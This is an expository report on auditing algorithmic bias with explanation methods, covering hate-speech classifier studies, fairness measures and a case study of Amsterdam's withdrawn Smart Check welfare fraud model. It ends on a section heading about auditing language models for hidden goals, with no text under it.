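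*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) covers 36,971 videos. It notes that its results come from a single period and may not hold in another. It also describes the results as an upper limit on what the algorithm can show, because scripted accounts behave more simply than people.

Nobody can repeat the Facebook audits that tested data brokers' attributes, because Facebook no longer offers those attributes. But the racial skew that Ali and colleagues reported in ad delivery was still present years later, in every pair of ads that Imana and colleagues ran without Facebook's Variance Reduction System (VRS).

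## Controlled tests of explanation methods as bias detectors

Ali and colleagues traced the skew in Facebook's ad delivery without an explanation method. It's hard to tell from real audits like theirs whether such a method would have helped, because auditors rarely know everything about the system they are testing. Researchers can test this by checking whether explanations reveal bias that they have planted in a model or can measure directly. In these tests, some methods were good at confirming a problem the auditor already suspected, but they were much less useful to someone who didn't know what to look for.

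### Planted defects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to take shortcuts. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of everyone who had not reached puberty, so that a model could estimate bone age from the tag. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on one of these signals, the researchers added the signal to images that lacked it. They classed the model as defective if more than 85% of these images moved to the class associated with the signal, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

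The tests then compared the explanations of defective and normal models, using three kinds of method. Feature attribution highlighted the parts of an image that mattered most to a prediction. Concept activation measured how much a prediction depended on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. Training-point ranking listed the training images that most influenced a prediction.

Attribution and concept activation methods could find a visible mark if the user knew about it and tested images that contained it. They were worse at detecting the blur. An auditor who has never heard of the tag would have no reason to seek out tagged images, so the researchers also explained images without it. On these images, no method could conclusively tell a defective model from a normal one. Attribution methods also gave false alarms by highlighting marks that the model did not rely on.

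The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. No explanation method helped the unwarned group spot the defective models. In the warned group, only concept activation helped, and only when the mark was visible.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) introduced a measure that scores every kind of explanation method on the same scale, and argued that some methods may detect shortcuts the user doesn't know about.

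These experiments used X-rays and dogs, but an auditor looking for racial bias often faces a similar problem. The auditor knows which groups to compare but not which input acts as a proxy for race, and the proxy may be as hard to notice as the blur.

### Hate speech classifiers

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* describes a much broader test on social bias. The researchers, at Saarland University and two Max Planck institutes, studied classifiers that decide whether an online comment is toxic. A biased classifier might call a sentence about Muslims toxic but the same sentence about Christians harmless. The researchers tested five language models, all small by current standards. They trained two, BERT and RoBERTa, on labelled comments, and gave written instructions to the other three, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters.

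The study covered race (Black and white), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish). It excluded comments containing slurs, because a slur is a good reason to call a comment toxic.

To measure the bias in a single prediction, they replaced the words for one group with the words for another and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original answer moved:

$$\text{unfairness}(x) = \Bigl| f(x) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr) \Bigr|$$

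Here $f$ is the probability the model gives to its original answer, $x$ is a comment about group $g$, $x^{(g')}$ is the same comment rewritten to be about group $g'$, and $k$ is the number of groups. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims an 80% probability of being toxic, but 55% when the comment is rewritten to be about Christians and 65% when it is rewritten to be about Jews. The average of the last two is 60%, so the unfairness is 20 percentage points. Unfairness was usually small in the real models. For race, it averaged 3.2 points in BERT and 2.6 in Qwen3-4B, one of the larger models.

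They also computed each word's attribution score, which says how much the word contributed to the prediction. A model's reliance on protected terms was the largest score, positive or negative, among the words that identified a group:

$$\text{reliance}(x) = a_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_{j \,\in\, \text{identity words}} |a_j|$$

If explanations can detect bias, the predictions with the highest reliance should also be the ones that change most when the group is different. The researchers tested 16 variants of the following methods:

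- attention, which uses the weights a model places on words as it processes them
- gradients and the related DeepLift, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word's numerical representation
- occlusion, which hides a word and records how the prediction changes
- KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP
- two methods that each work on only one type of model

Gradient methods produce many numbers for each word. The researchers combined these by taking either the mean, in which positive and negative numbers can cancel out, or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), which ignores their signs.

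The table gives the correlation between reliance and unfairness for racial bias, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The paper concludes that occlusion and L2 methods are effective at identifying biased predictions. That conclusion is reasonable for BERT, but a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness. KernelSHAP did badly on both models, which is a concern for auditors who use SHAP by default.

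In a more encouraging analysis, the researchers flagged the half of Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions with the highest gradient scores. The flagged predictions shifted by 5.02 points on average when the race was changed, and the rest by 0.09, so the flagged half contained about 98% of the measured unfairness. High scores may partly reflect the model's uncertainty, since a very confident prediction hardly shifts when any word is changed. An auditor could still use the scores to halve the number of comments to review.

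An auditor who can query the model and has a list of identity words could swap the words instead of using explanations, as the researchers did to establish the ground truth. Occlusion is similar to a swap, which probably explains part of its success. Explanations are more useful where a swap would produce nonsense, such as changing "Muslims" to "Christians" in a comment about fasting for Ramadan.

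The list of words can be short. When the researchers used only "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her" instead of 222 words for each gender, the results barely changed. But some biases don't depend on identity words, so no such list would reveal them. For example, earlier research cited in the study found that hate speech classifiers were biased against African American English.

### Good explanations of the wrong thing

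In the hate speech study, neither of the two faithfulness criteria tested was a good guide to how well an explanation method detects bias. Faithfulness criteria also conflict with each other, as they do for credit refusals. On BERT, the DecompX method scored best on both criteria but reached a correlation of only 0.40 with unfairness. Occlusion without direction had the highest correlation but one of the worst scores for comprehensiveness. The criteria cover every word in a comment and measure the effect of removing words, while the bias test covers only identity words and replaces them.

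Asking a language model whether a prediction was biased worked worse. Qwen3-4B reported bias in only 86 of its 4,000 answers, and these were less biased on average than the others. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, flagged 399 of the 4,000. These changed by 4.42 points on average, compared with 2.35 for the rest, so it could detect some bias but missed most of it. Today's leading models might do better.

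A feature can also receive a large attribution without deciding the case, as with the credit applicant whose postal code was decisive at one cut-off but not at another. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* measures how much this matters on US census records, using high income as a stand-in for success in a job application. It uses the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen biased decision above a randomly chosen unbiased one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The share of the attribution that fell on protected features had an AUC of 0.265, so it tended to rank unbiased decisions above biased ones. An applicant far below the cut-off can have a large share and still fail without those features, while a small share can decide a close case. Measuring how far the model's score moves without the protected features gave an AUC of 0.963, but this is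 less impressive than it looks because the paper defines a biased decision as one that flips when those same features are neutralised.

### Choosing a fair model and training one

The hate speech researchers next tested whether explanations could be used to pick the fairest of several models. They used seven versions of each trained model and four of each instructed model, most of which had a treatment meant to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by their average reliance on identity words in one set of comments, then compared that ranking with the versions' unfairness on another set.

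No explanation method consistently did as well as measuring unfairness directly in the first set. For the instructed models, that measurement ranked the versions perfectly. Explanations also often took more computing time, so the researchers advise against using them for this purpose. They suspect that debiasing also changes the attributions, which would make scores comparable within a model but not between models. Gaps in error rates between groups were even harder to predict. Neither explanations nor the same gaps measured in the first set ranked the models better than chance.

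Explanations were more useful in training. The researchers added a penalty for relying on identity words to the quantity that the model learns to minimise:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

The first term measures mistakes, the second is the average attribution to identity words, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. This training consistently narrowed the gap between groups in false negative rates, the share of toxic comments about each group that the model missed. With integrated gradients, a gradient method, the racial gap in BERT fell from 8.9 points to 2.1, and accuracy from 79.0% to 78.0%.

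Other gaps sometimes widened. With the same method, BERT's accuracy gap between races rose from 1.6 to 3.3 points, even when the researchers chose $\alpha$ to make the model equally accurate for both. Earlier work had found that such penalties could make a model less fair. The Saarland team attributes its better results to choosing $\alpha$ with fairness in mind, whereas the earlier researchers considered only accuracy.

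A model trained this way might look unbiased only because it has learned to keep certain attributions low. The researchers therefore repeated the detection test on versions of BERT trained to reduce racial bias. Occlusion and most L2 methods still worked, but attention became much less informative, especially after training that had penalised attention. An auditor should find out which explanation method the developer used in training, then check the model with a different one.

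### What people notice

In the same study, six people looked at explanations of 48 predictions and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with measured unfairness when the explanations came from occlusion without direction, and 0.40 when they came from attention. The correlation was only 0.12 for the explanations they found easiest to interpret, which came from another gradient method. Nobody rated the predictions without an explanation, so the test doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

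In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more people, using a dashboard they built for software that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The dashboard shows four fairness measures, including the impact ratio, but no feature attributions. The 10,000 candidates were invented, and the researchers had built in biases related to age, gender and language fluency.

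In one study, 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers were asked to choose an attribute, such as gender, and name the group that suffered the most bias. Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" where the answer should have been "female", and the remaining 14 were wrong, vague or unable to say. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers.

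Participants who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed, but more time might not help everyone, since careful people may both take longer and make fewer mistakes. Participants who understood the measures better were no more likely to succeed. The typical participant scored only 43% on a test of understanding after using the dashboard, up from 40% before. Those already familiar with fairness measures felt more confident but scored little better than the rest. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that someone can identify the worst-off group from the screen without knowing what the measures mean.

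(The measures are easy to mix up. The paper warns that some people may think a high impact ratio means the software is fair "when it actually indicates the opposite". By the paper's own definition, a high ratio does point towards equal treatment.)

Participants also had to look for the cause of a bias. The dashboard had a page for this that showed how strongly the candidates' attributes were related to one another, but only ten participants used it. Seven participants named that page as the most helpful part of the dashboard, though only two of them had used it for the task.

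### How an average can hide a bias

A partial dependence plot is a popular picture of how one input affects a model's predictions. To draw one for age, an auditor sets everyone's age to 30, leaves their other details alone and averages the predictions, then does the same for 31, 32 and so on:

$$PD(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(v,\, x_i^{\text{other}}\bigr)$$

Here $v$ is age and $x_i^{\text{other}}$ is the rest of person $i$'s details. Hansen and Loftus (2023) argue in *Model-Agnostic Auditing* that such plots can hide unfairness. They simulated a job market in which getting older raised one gender's chance of an interview and lowered the other's. The made-up figures below, for a model that screens 100 men and 100 women, show how this affects the plot.

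| Age | Chance of interview, men | Chance of interview, women | Height of the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 45 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 60% | 40% | 50% |

A woman of 60 is only two thirds as likely to be selected as a man of the same age, but the plot is a flat line, which suggests that age doesn't matter. If equal numbers of men and women apply at each of these ages, a comparison by sex alone also shows no difference, because 50% of each group are selected. New York's hiring audits would miss this bias too, since they don't cover age.

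An auditor who drew separate plots for men and women would see it immediately. The auditor could also draw an individual conditional expectation plot, which has a line for each person. Half the lines would rise and half would fall, so even an auditor without data on gender could see that the average was misleading.

Separate plots don't solve the other problems that Hansen and Loftus describe. In their simulation, age and gender also affect how much experience people have. A plot of a model that uses only experience shows nothing about age or gender, although experience may carry the effects of earlier discrimination. The data can also mislead. Of 2,000 simulated job seekers, 63% of one gender applied and only 23% of the other, so an auditor working from applicants' records would know little about the people who didn't apply.

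Hansen and Loftus question whether an auditor should rely on any explanation computed only from inputs and outputs when the stakes are high and the parties disagree. Their simulation supports a narrower conclusion. An auditor with black-box access can find the bias in the table by submitting a man and a woman of the same age, and the main difficulty is thinking of that comparison. To recognise experience as a proxy or notice the missing applicants, the auditor needs information that even the model's full code would not provide.

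### Comparing explanations across groups

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, propose using explanations to define fairness. Comparing selection rates or scores shows whether two groups get equal outcomes. Mougan and colleagues say a model gives equal treatment only if its explanations also have the same distribution in both groups. In symbols,

$$\text{equal outcomes: } f(X) \perp Z, \qquad \text{equal treatment: } S(f, X) \perp Z$$

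where $f(X)$ is the model's output, $S(f,X)$ is the full list of Shapley attributions for a person, $Z$ is the person's group, and $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of".

Equal treatment implies equal outcomes. A person's attributions add up to the difference between their score and the average, so if the attributions have the same distribution in both groups, the scores do too. The reverse isn't true because differences can cancel out. For example, if an employer's model adds up a test result and years of experience, one group's higher test results can offset its fewer years of experience.

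| | Average attribution to test | Average attribution to experience | Average score compared with everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Group B | −10 | +10 | 0 |

If both groups have the same distribution of scores, any cut-off will select the same share of each, and an audit of outcomes will find no gap. Comparing the attributions, however, shows that the model favours group A for its test results and group B for its experience. If the test became easier and everyone did well on it, group A would lose its advantage and a gap in outcomes would appear.

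Checking only the attribution to the protected characteristic can miss differences in how a model scores groups. A lender's model that takes income but not race as an input will have an attribution of zero for race, but its scores will still differ by race if incomes do.

To test for equal treatment, Mougan and colleagues train a second model, the inspector, to predict people's group from their attributions alone. They measure its AUC on people outside its training data. An AUC close to 0.5 means the inspector can't distinguish the groups, and a significantly higher one is evidence of unequal treatment. If the inspector is a weighted sum of the attributions, its weights show which ones distinguish the groups.

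One test used artificial data in which one input was related to group membership. When the audited model used that input, the inspector's AUC rose with the strength of the relationship. When the model did not use it, the AUC stayed near 0.5, while a check of the data alone gave a false positive. On US census records, the inspector detected differences between racial groups that a comparison of predicted incomes missed. Education contributed most to these differences, and hours worked contributed less.

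The test is very strict. In the example above, the model applies the same formula to everyone, and the attributions differ only because the groups have different test results and experience. Almost any useful hiring model would fail if men and women differed in a qualification it used. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* sets out a condition that avoids this, which is that explanations should have the same distribution among people with the same relevant qualifications:

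$$P\bigl(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x_{\text{rel}}, A = a\bigr) = P\bigl(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x_{\text{rel}}, A = b\bigr)$$

Here $E(X)$ is the explanation, $X_{\text{rel}}$ the relevant qualifications and $A$ the protected characteristic. A hiring model could then reward experience, but it could not give two equally qualified applicants systematically different explanations because of their group. Somebody still has to decide which qualifications are relevant, and the parties to a discrimination case often disagree about this.

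An auditor can compare explanations without knowing people's actual outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* therefore recommends the method for monitoring a model after deployment, before its predictions take effect. The auditor does need to know people's groups and be able to compute reliable attributions. But *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) tested four explanation methods on four datasets and found that explanation quality differed significantly between groups. If attributions are noisier for one group, the inspector could detect that noise and report unequal treatment where there is none.

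### Safeguards against misleading explanations

A dishonest developer can keep the explanations of a discriminatory model from revealing its discrimination. Researchers have proposed several safeguards, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold.

Auditors can start by collecting data of their own. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, consider a regulator that wants to know whether a platform's answers to its queries are genuine. (An auditor needs genuine answers before checking whether the explanations fit them.) The regulator gathers cases for which it already knows the right answer, such as posts that a content filter clearly ought to allow. It then regards only reasonably accurate models as plausible:

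$$\mathcal{H}_a = \{\,h : L(h, D_a) < \tau\,\}$$

Here $L(h, D_a)$ is the error of model $h$ on the regulator's data $D_a$, and $\tau$ is a limit that an honest platform should stay under. Suppose the regulator has 1,000 such posts and expects an honest platform to misjudge fewer than 10% of them. If the platform's answers treat every group equally but are wrong on 16% of the posts, the regulator has reason to doubt that they come from the model the public uses.

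Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call this set of plausible models the auditor's prior. An auditor could also base a prior on knowledge of the type of model the company uses. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that no prior can guarantee protection if the company knows what it is, so the regulator has to use secret data rather than a public dataset. They also assume that an honest company always stays under the limit. In practice, a strict limit may lead to false accusations, and a loose one may let altered answers through. In hiring and lending, the auditor may not be able to find the right answers, because rejected applicants have no later results to check and records of past decisions may contain the bias the auditor is looking for.

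Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, present a method that does not need to know the correct answers. It directly compares how a model treats people from different groups and learns where in the data the disparity is largest. This gives the auditor some explanation of the bias without feature attributions, and without revealing enough to copy the company's model. The method requires a pool of cases that represents the people the system is used on, and its protection against false answers assumes that the company falsifies answers less than half the time.

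An auditor with direct access to the model can compute explanations without relying on the company's software, which is one argument for white-box access to language models. The auditor still has to assume that the company has handed over the model it really uses. Access also doesn't remove the limitations of the explanation methods. For example, a partial dependence plot of the deployed model can still be misleadingly flat.

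Standard documentation addresses cases where people misread honest explanations. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give the example of a bank that tells a rejected applicant to increase her account balance from 4,000 to 14,000 dollars. She plans to save the money over two years, assuming that a balance above 14,000 dollars would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. Both assumptions may be wrong if the model is complicated.

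They propose that the provider attach a card to each explanation, stating where it holds. Their sample card, for a simple model trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that any larger amount would also work and that housing makes no difference, but that the advice may fail if the applicant opens a checking account or changes jobs. The card also says that similar applicants younger than 26.5 would get the same advice. This suggests that the model uses age, a fact that the original explanation omitted and a fairness auditor would want to know.

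The cards depend on the provider being honest and able to work out where an explanation holds. Working this out is easy for the small decision tree in the example but may be much harder for a large model. However, a card contains specific claims that an auditor with black-box access can test. For this card, the auditor could submit the same application twice, with savings of 200 and 500 Deutschmarks, and see whether the model approves both.

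## Amsterdam's welfare model: readable by design and still withdrawn

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models, not on black boxes that need explanation methods. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she reasoned that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since one that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. She also disputed that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least on records with meaningful inputs such as income. Amsterdam built a model of the kind she recommends, called Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. The city tested it for bias, corrected it, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it the same year.

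Amsterdam had reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The scandal brought down the cabinet in 2021. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city mainly wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. Trouw investigated Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the fullest account of their findings.

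### How Smart Check scored an application

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city's model, Smart Check, was supposed to take over the first selection, flagging fewer people and finding errors in a larger share of them. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision.

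The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". City officials admitted that this label was open to interpretation. Like the cost target in the health-risk score, it could therefore build past unfairness into the answers the model was trained to predict. The model used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, income, assets, housing situation and the number of addresses on record. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes.

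Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine (EBM). This kind of model learns one curve for each input and adds up their values:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{15}(x_{15})$$

Here $p$ is the risk score, $\beta_0$ is a starting value, and $f_j(x_j)$ is the height of the curve for input $j$ at the applicant's value. The training software builds the curves in many small steps, correcting one input's curve at a time. EBMs can also include terms for pairs of inputs, which are harder to read. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The following figures are made up.

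| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.2 |
| Received benefits before | +0.3 |
| Some savings | −0.1 |
| Three addresses on record | +0.4 |
| All other inputs together | 0 |
| Total | 0.4 |

A total of 0.4 corresponds to a score of $1/(1+e^{-0.4}) = 0.60$, so the model flags this applicant. If the addresses had added nothing, the score would have been 0.50 and the model would not have flagged the application. These contributions are the terms the model itself adds up, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent its calculation.

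### Which mistakes the city counted

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four ways of measuring the original model's bias.

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
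| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch citizenship by the first three measures and Dutch citizens by the last. The city chose the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate put too much emphasis on efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because it requires checking only the people the model flagged, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people it didn't flag had nothing to investigate.

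However, an equal false positive share doesn't give people with correct applications an equal chance of being wrongly flagged. The percentages in the table imply that 53% of the Dutch citizens and 40% of the other applicants had nothing to investigate. If the city had lowered the other applicants' false positive share to match the Dutch citizens' 13.7%, their false positive rate would have been $0.137/0.403 = 34\%$, still about a third higher than the Dutch rate of 25.9%.

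### Correcting the model by reweighting

Before the pilot, the city ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

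The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Investigation-worthy applicants counted for more if they had a Western nationality and for less if they had a non-Western one. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, they did the reverse. The standard formula for such weights is

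$$w(g, y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g, y)}$$

where $g$ is the group, $y$ is the label and $P$ is a share of the training data. Suppose there are 100 past cases from each group.

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, nothing to investigate | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, nothing to investigate | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

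In the weighted data, half of each group is worth investigating, so the model gains much less from any input that is only a proxy for nationality.

On the old applications, the correction nearly equalized the false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants. But the bias against men remained, and the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The original model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened this gap. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

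Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the trade-off between fairness measures by comparing it to whack-a-mole and calling it mathematically guaranteed. A model usually can't satisfy every measure at once, but reducing one gap doesn't necessarily widen all the others. For example, flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would have narrowed the first three gaps in the earlier table. It would probably have widened the fourth, because the remaining flags would have been on the highest-scoring cases, where flags are more often right.

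### What happened in the pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model in the spring and summer of 2023. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. Both biases had reversed since the first test.

In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports found that in the pilot, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. But according to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, false positives decreased, and the bias analysis was inconclusive.

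Lighthouse's account of the model's accuracy is more convincing than the city's because it rests on tables of outcomes that the city supplied, while the city's page gives no figures. But neither comparison is very firm. Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' first selection during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two methods' choices on the same applications. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model "out of use" but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff.

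### Why the corrected model behaved differently

The excess of flags has a likely cause. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, because they were all people whom somebody had already decided to investigate. Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A model trained on the first population will overestimate the risk in the second unless somebody adjusts its scores or its cut-off. Assuming that the cases under each label otherwise look alike in both populations, the adjustment is

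$$\text{real odds} = \text{score odds} \times \frac{0.07/0.93}{0.5/0.5}$$

A score of 0.56 means odds of $0.56/0.44 = 1.27$. Multiplied by 0.075, this gives real odds of 0.096, or about a 9% chance that the person was worth investigating. To flag only people who were more likely than not to be worth investigating, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.93. These figures are rough because the caseworkers' 7% may not be the true rate, but they are consistent with Lighthouse's conclusion that 0.56 was probably too low.

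A cut-off that is too low doesn't explain why the biases reversed, and Lighthouse Reports does not claim to know why they did. The correction may have been too strong. The developers chose the weights to close a gap in their existing data, so if the original model would have shown a smaller gap among the new applicants, the same weights would have reversed it.

The city never corrected for gender, though, so overshooting can't easily explain why the corrected model still wrongly flagged more men than women on the old applications but more women than men in the pilot. Something else probably changed, such as the mix of applicants or the way staff judged the flagged cases. The pilot's pattern resembled that of the caseworkers, and city employees decided which flags counted as wrong. As at pymetrics, good results on one set of people did not carry over to the next.

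Chance could also explain the gap. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the z-test from the pymetrics study gives only 1.4, below the usual threshold of 1.96. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, the same ratio would give about 2.2. So a 22% gap in a pilot of this size may or may not be a real bias, which makes the city's word "inconclusive" easier to understand.

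### What the auditors could read, and what they had to measure

Amsterdam promptly released its code, documentation and several versions of the model, after Lighthouse Reports had struggled for over a year to get similar material from other authorities. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing the applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead wrote tests, which city officials ran on the real data before sending back totals for each group. The journalists had to trust these totals. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results differed from its own bias report by more than rounding could explain.

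With access to the model, the journalists could confirm which 15 inputs it used and build an imaginary applicant to see how each detail changed the score. Readability also helped the city's advisory council of welfare clients, which discussed the proposed inputs with the developers. The developers then removed some of them, including age.

A curve can't show bias between groups by itself, because the bias also depends on who applies. As with a weighted sum, the gap between two groups' average totals is made up of one part per input, here the difference between the groups' average values on that input's curve. Say the curve for addresses adds 0.4 for anyone with three or more addresses and nothing for anyone else. If half of group A and a quarter of group B have that many, the input raises group A's average by 0.1 relative to group B's. If the proportions are reversed among next year's applicants,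 the same curve will raise group B's average by 0.1 relative to group A's.

The city could have calculated this for every input, before and during the pilot, to see which ones had changed sides. An EBM makes the calculation exact, an advantage over a black box, but Lighthouse's published analysis compares only outcomes, so this advantage went unused. The calculation would have explained only the scores, not whether a flag was wrong, which depended on an employee's judgement.

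Readable curves are most useful when an expert can recognise that one is wrong. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues used a related model to predict deaths from pneumonia and found that asthma appeared to lower the risk. Doctors could explain this because hospitals treated asthma patients more intensively. No comparable body of knowledge exists about how many addresses an honest welfare applicant should have.

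A readable score is not a legal justification either. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, explain that Dutch authorities must give reasons for their decisions, but that many specific rules apply only to formal decisions, and using an algorithm does not count as one. Broader principles such as care and impartiality do apply, but are too vague to determine which inputs or fairness measures an authority should use. Meuwese and colleagues propose that panels close to the practice build up reasoned judgements on individual cases, somewhat as courts build up case law.

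The Amsterdam case is fairly consistent with Rudin's argument. Nobody had to argue about what the model had computed, and a black box trained on the same cases would have had the same doubtful labels and the same mismatch with real applicants. The case doesn't test her claim about accuracy, because the published accounts include no comparison with a black box. It does show that most of the work of a fairness audit remains after an interpretable model is chosen. Lighthouse Reports had also found bias in Rotterdam's welfare model, which was much harder to read, by testing its results. In both cities, the auditors depended more on access to the model and its outcomes than on being able to read it.

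### The clients' objections and the officials' reply

The Participation Council, whose 15 members included welfare recipients and their advocates, heard about the plan in late 2021. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. It objected to using age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control over algorithms. It also considered it disproportionate to process everyone's personal data when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers could address the objection to age by removing that input, but no bias test could answer the objection about proportionality, because it would apply even to a perfectly fair model.

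Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, criticised the reweighting. He argued that correcting for nationality might leave the model unfair to migrant women, and correcting for migrant women might leave it unfair to those in certain neighbourhoods. Each subgroup is smaller than the last, so bias against it is harder to detect. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project because the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

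Others reject risk profiling altogether. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) describes it as an extension of older systems that sorted people to maintain social and racial hierarchies. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a study of benefit recipients found that even a right of appeal would raise their trust in such systems only slightly.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, but according to openresearch.amsterdam, this condition could not be met with certainty. Groot Wassink also had a political reason, later telling the council that he would have found it very difficult to defend an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000,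 plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In interviews for the Pulitzer Center account, two others questioned the city's return to caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said this was also a decision, since the city's own analysis had found caseworkers biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this.

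Berkers and Chen are right that certainty was an impossible condition, which the caseworkers couldn't have met either. But the pilot gave the city little evidence that Smart Check was better than the caseworkers, so the argument supports correcting the caseworkers' selection process more than reviving the model. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in that process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

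## Language models: auditing for hidden goals with interpretability tools

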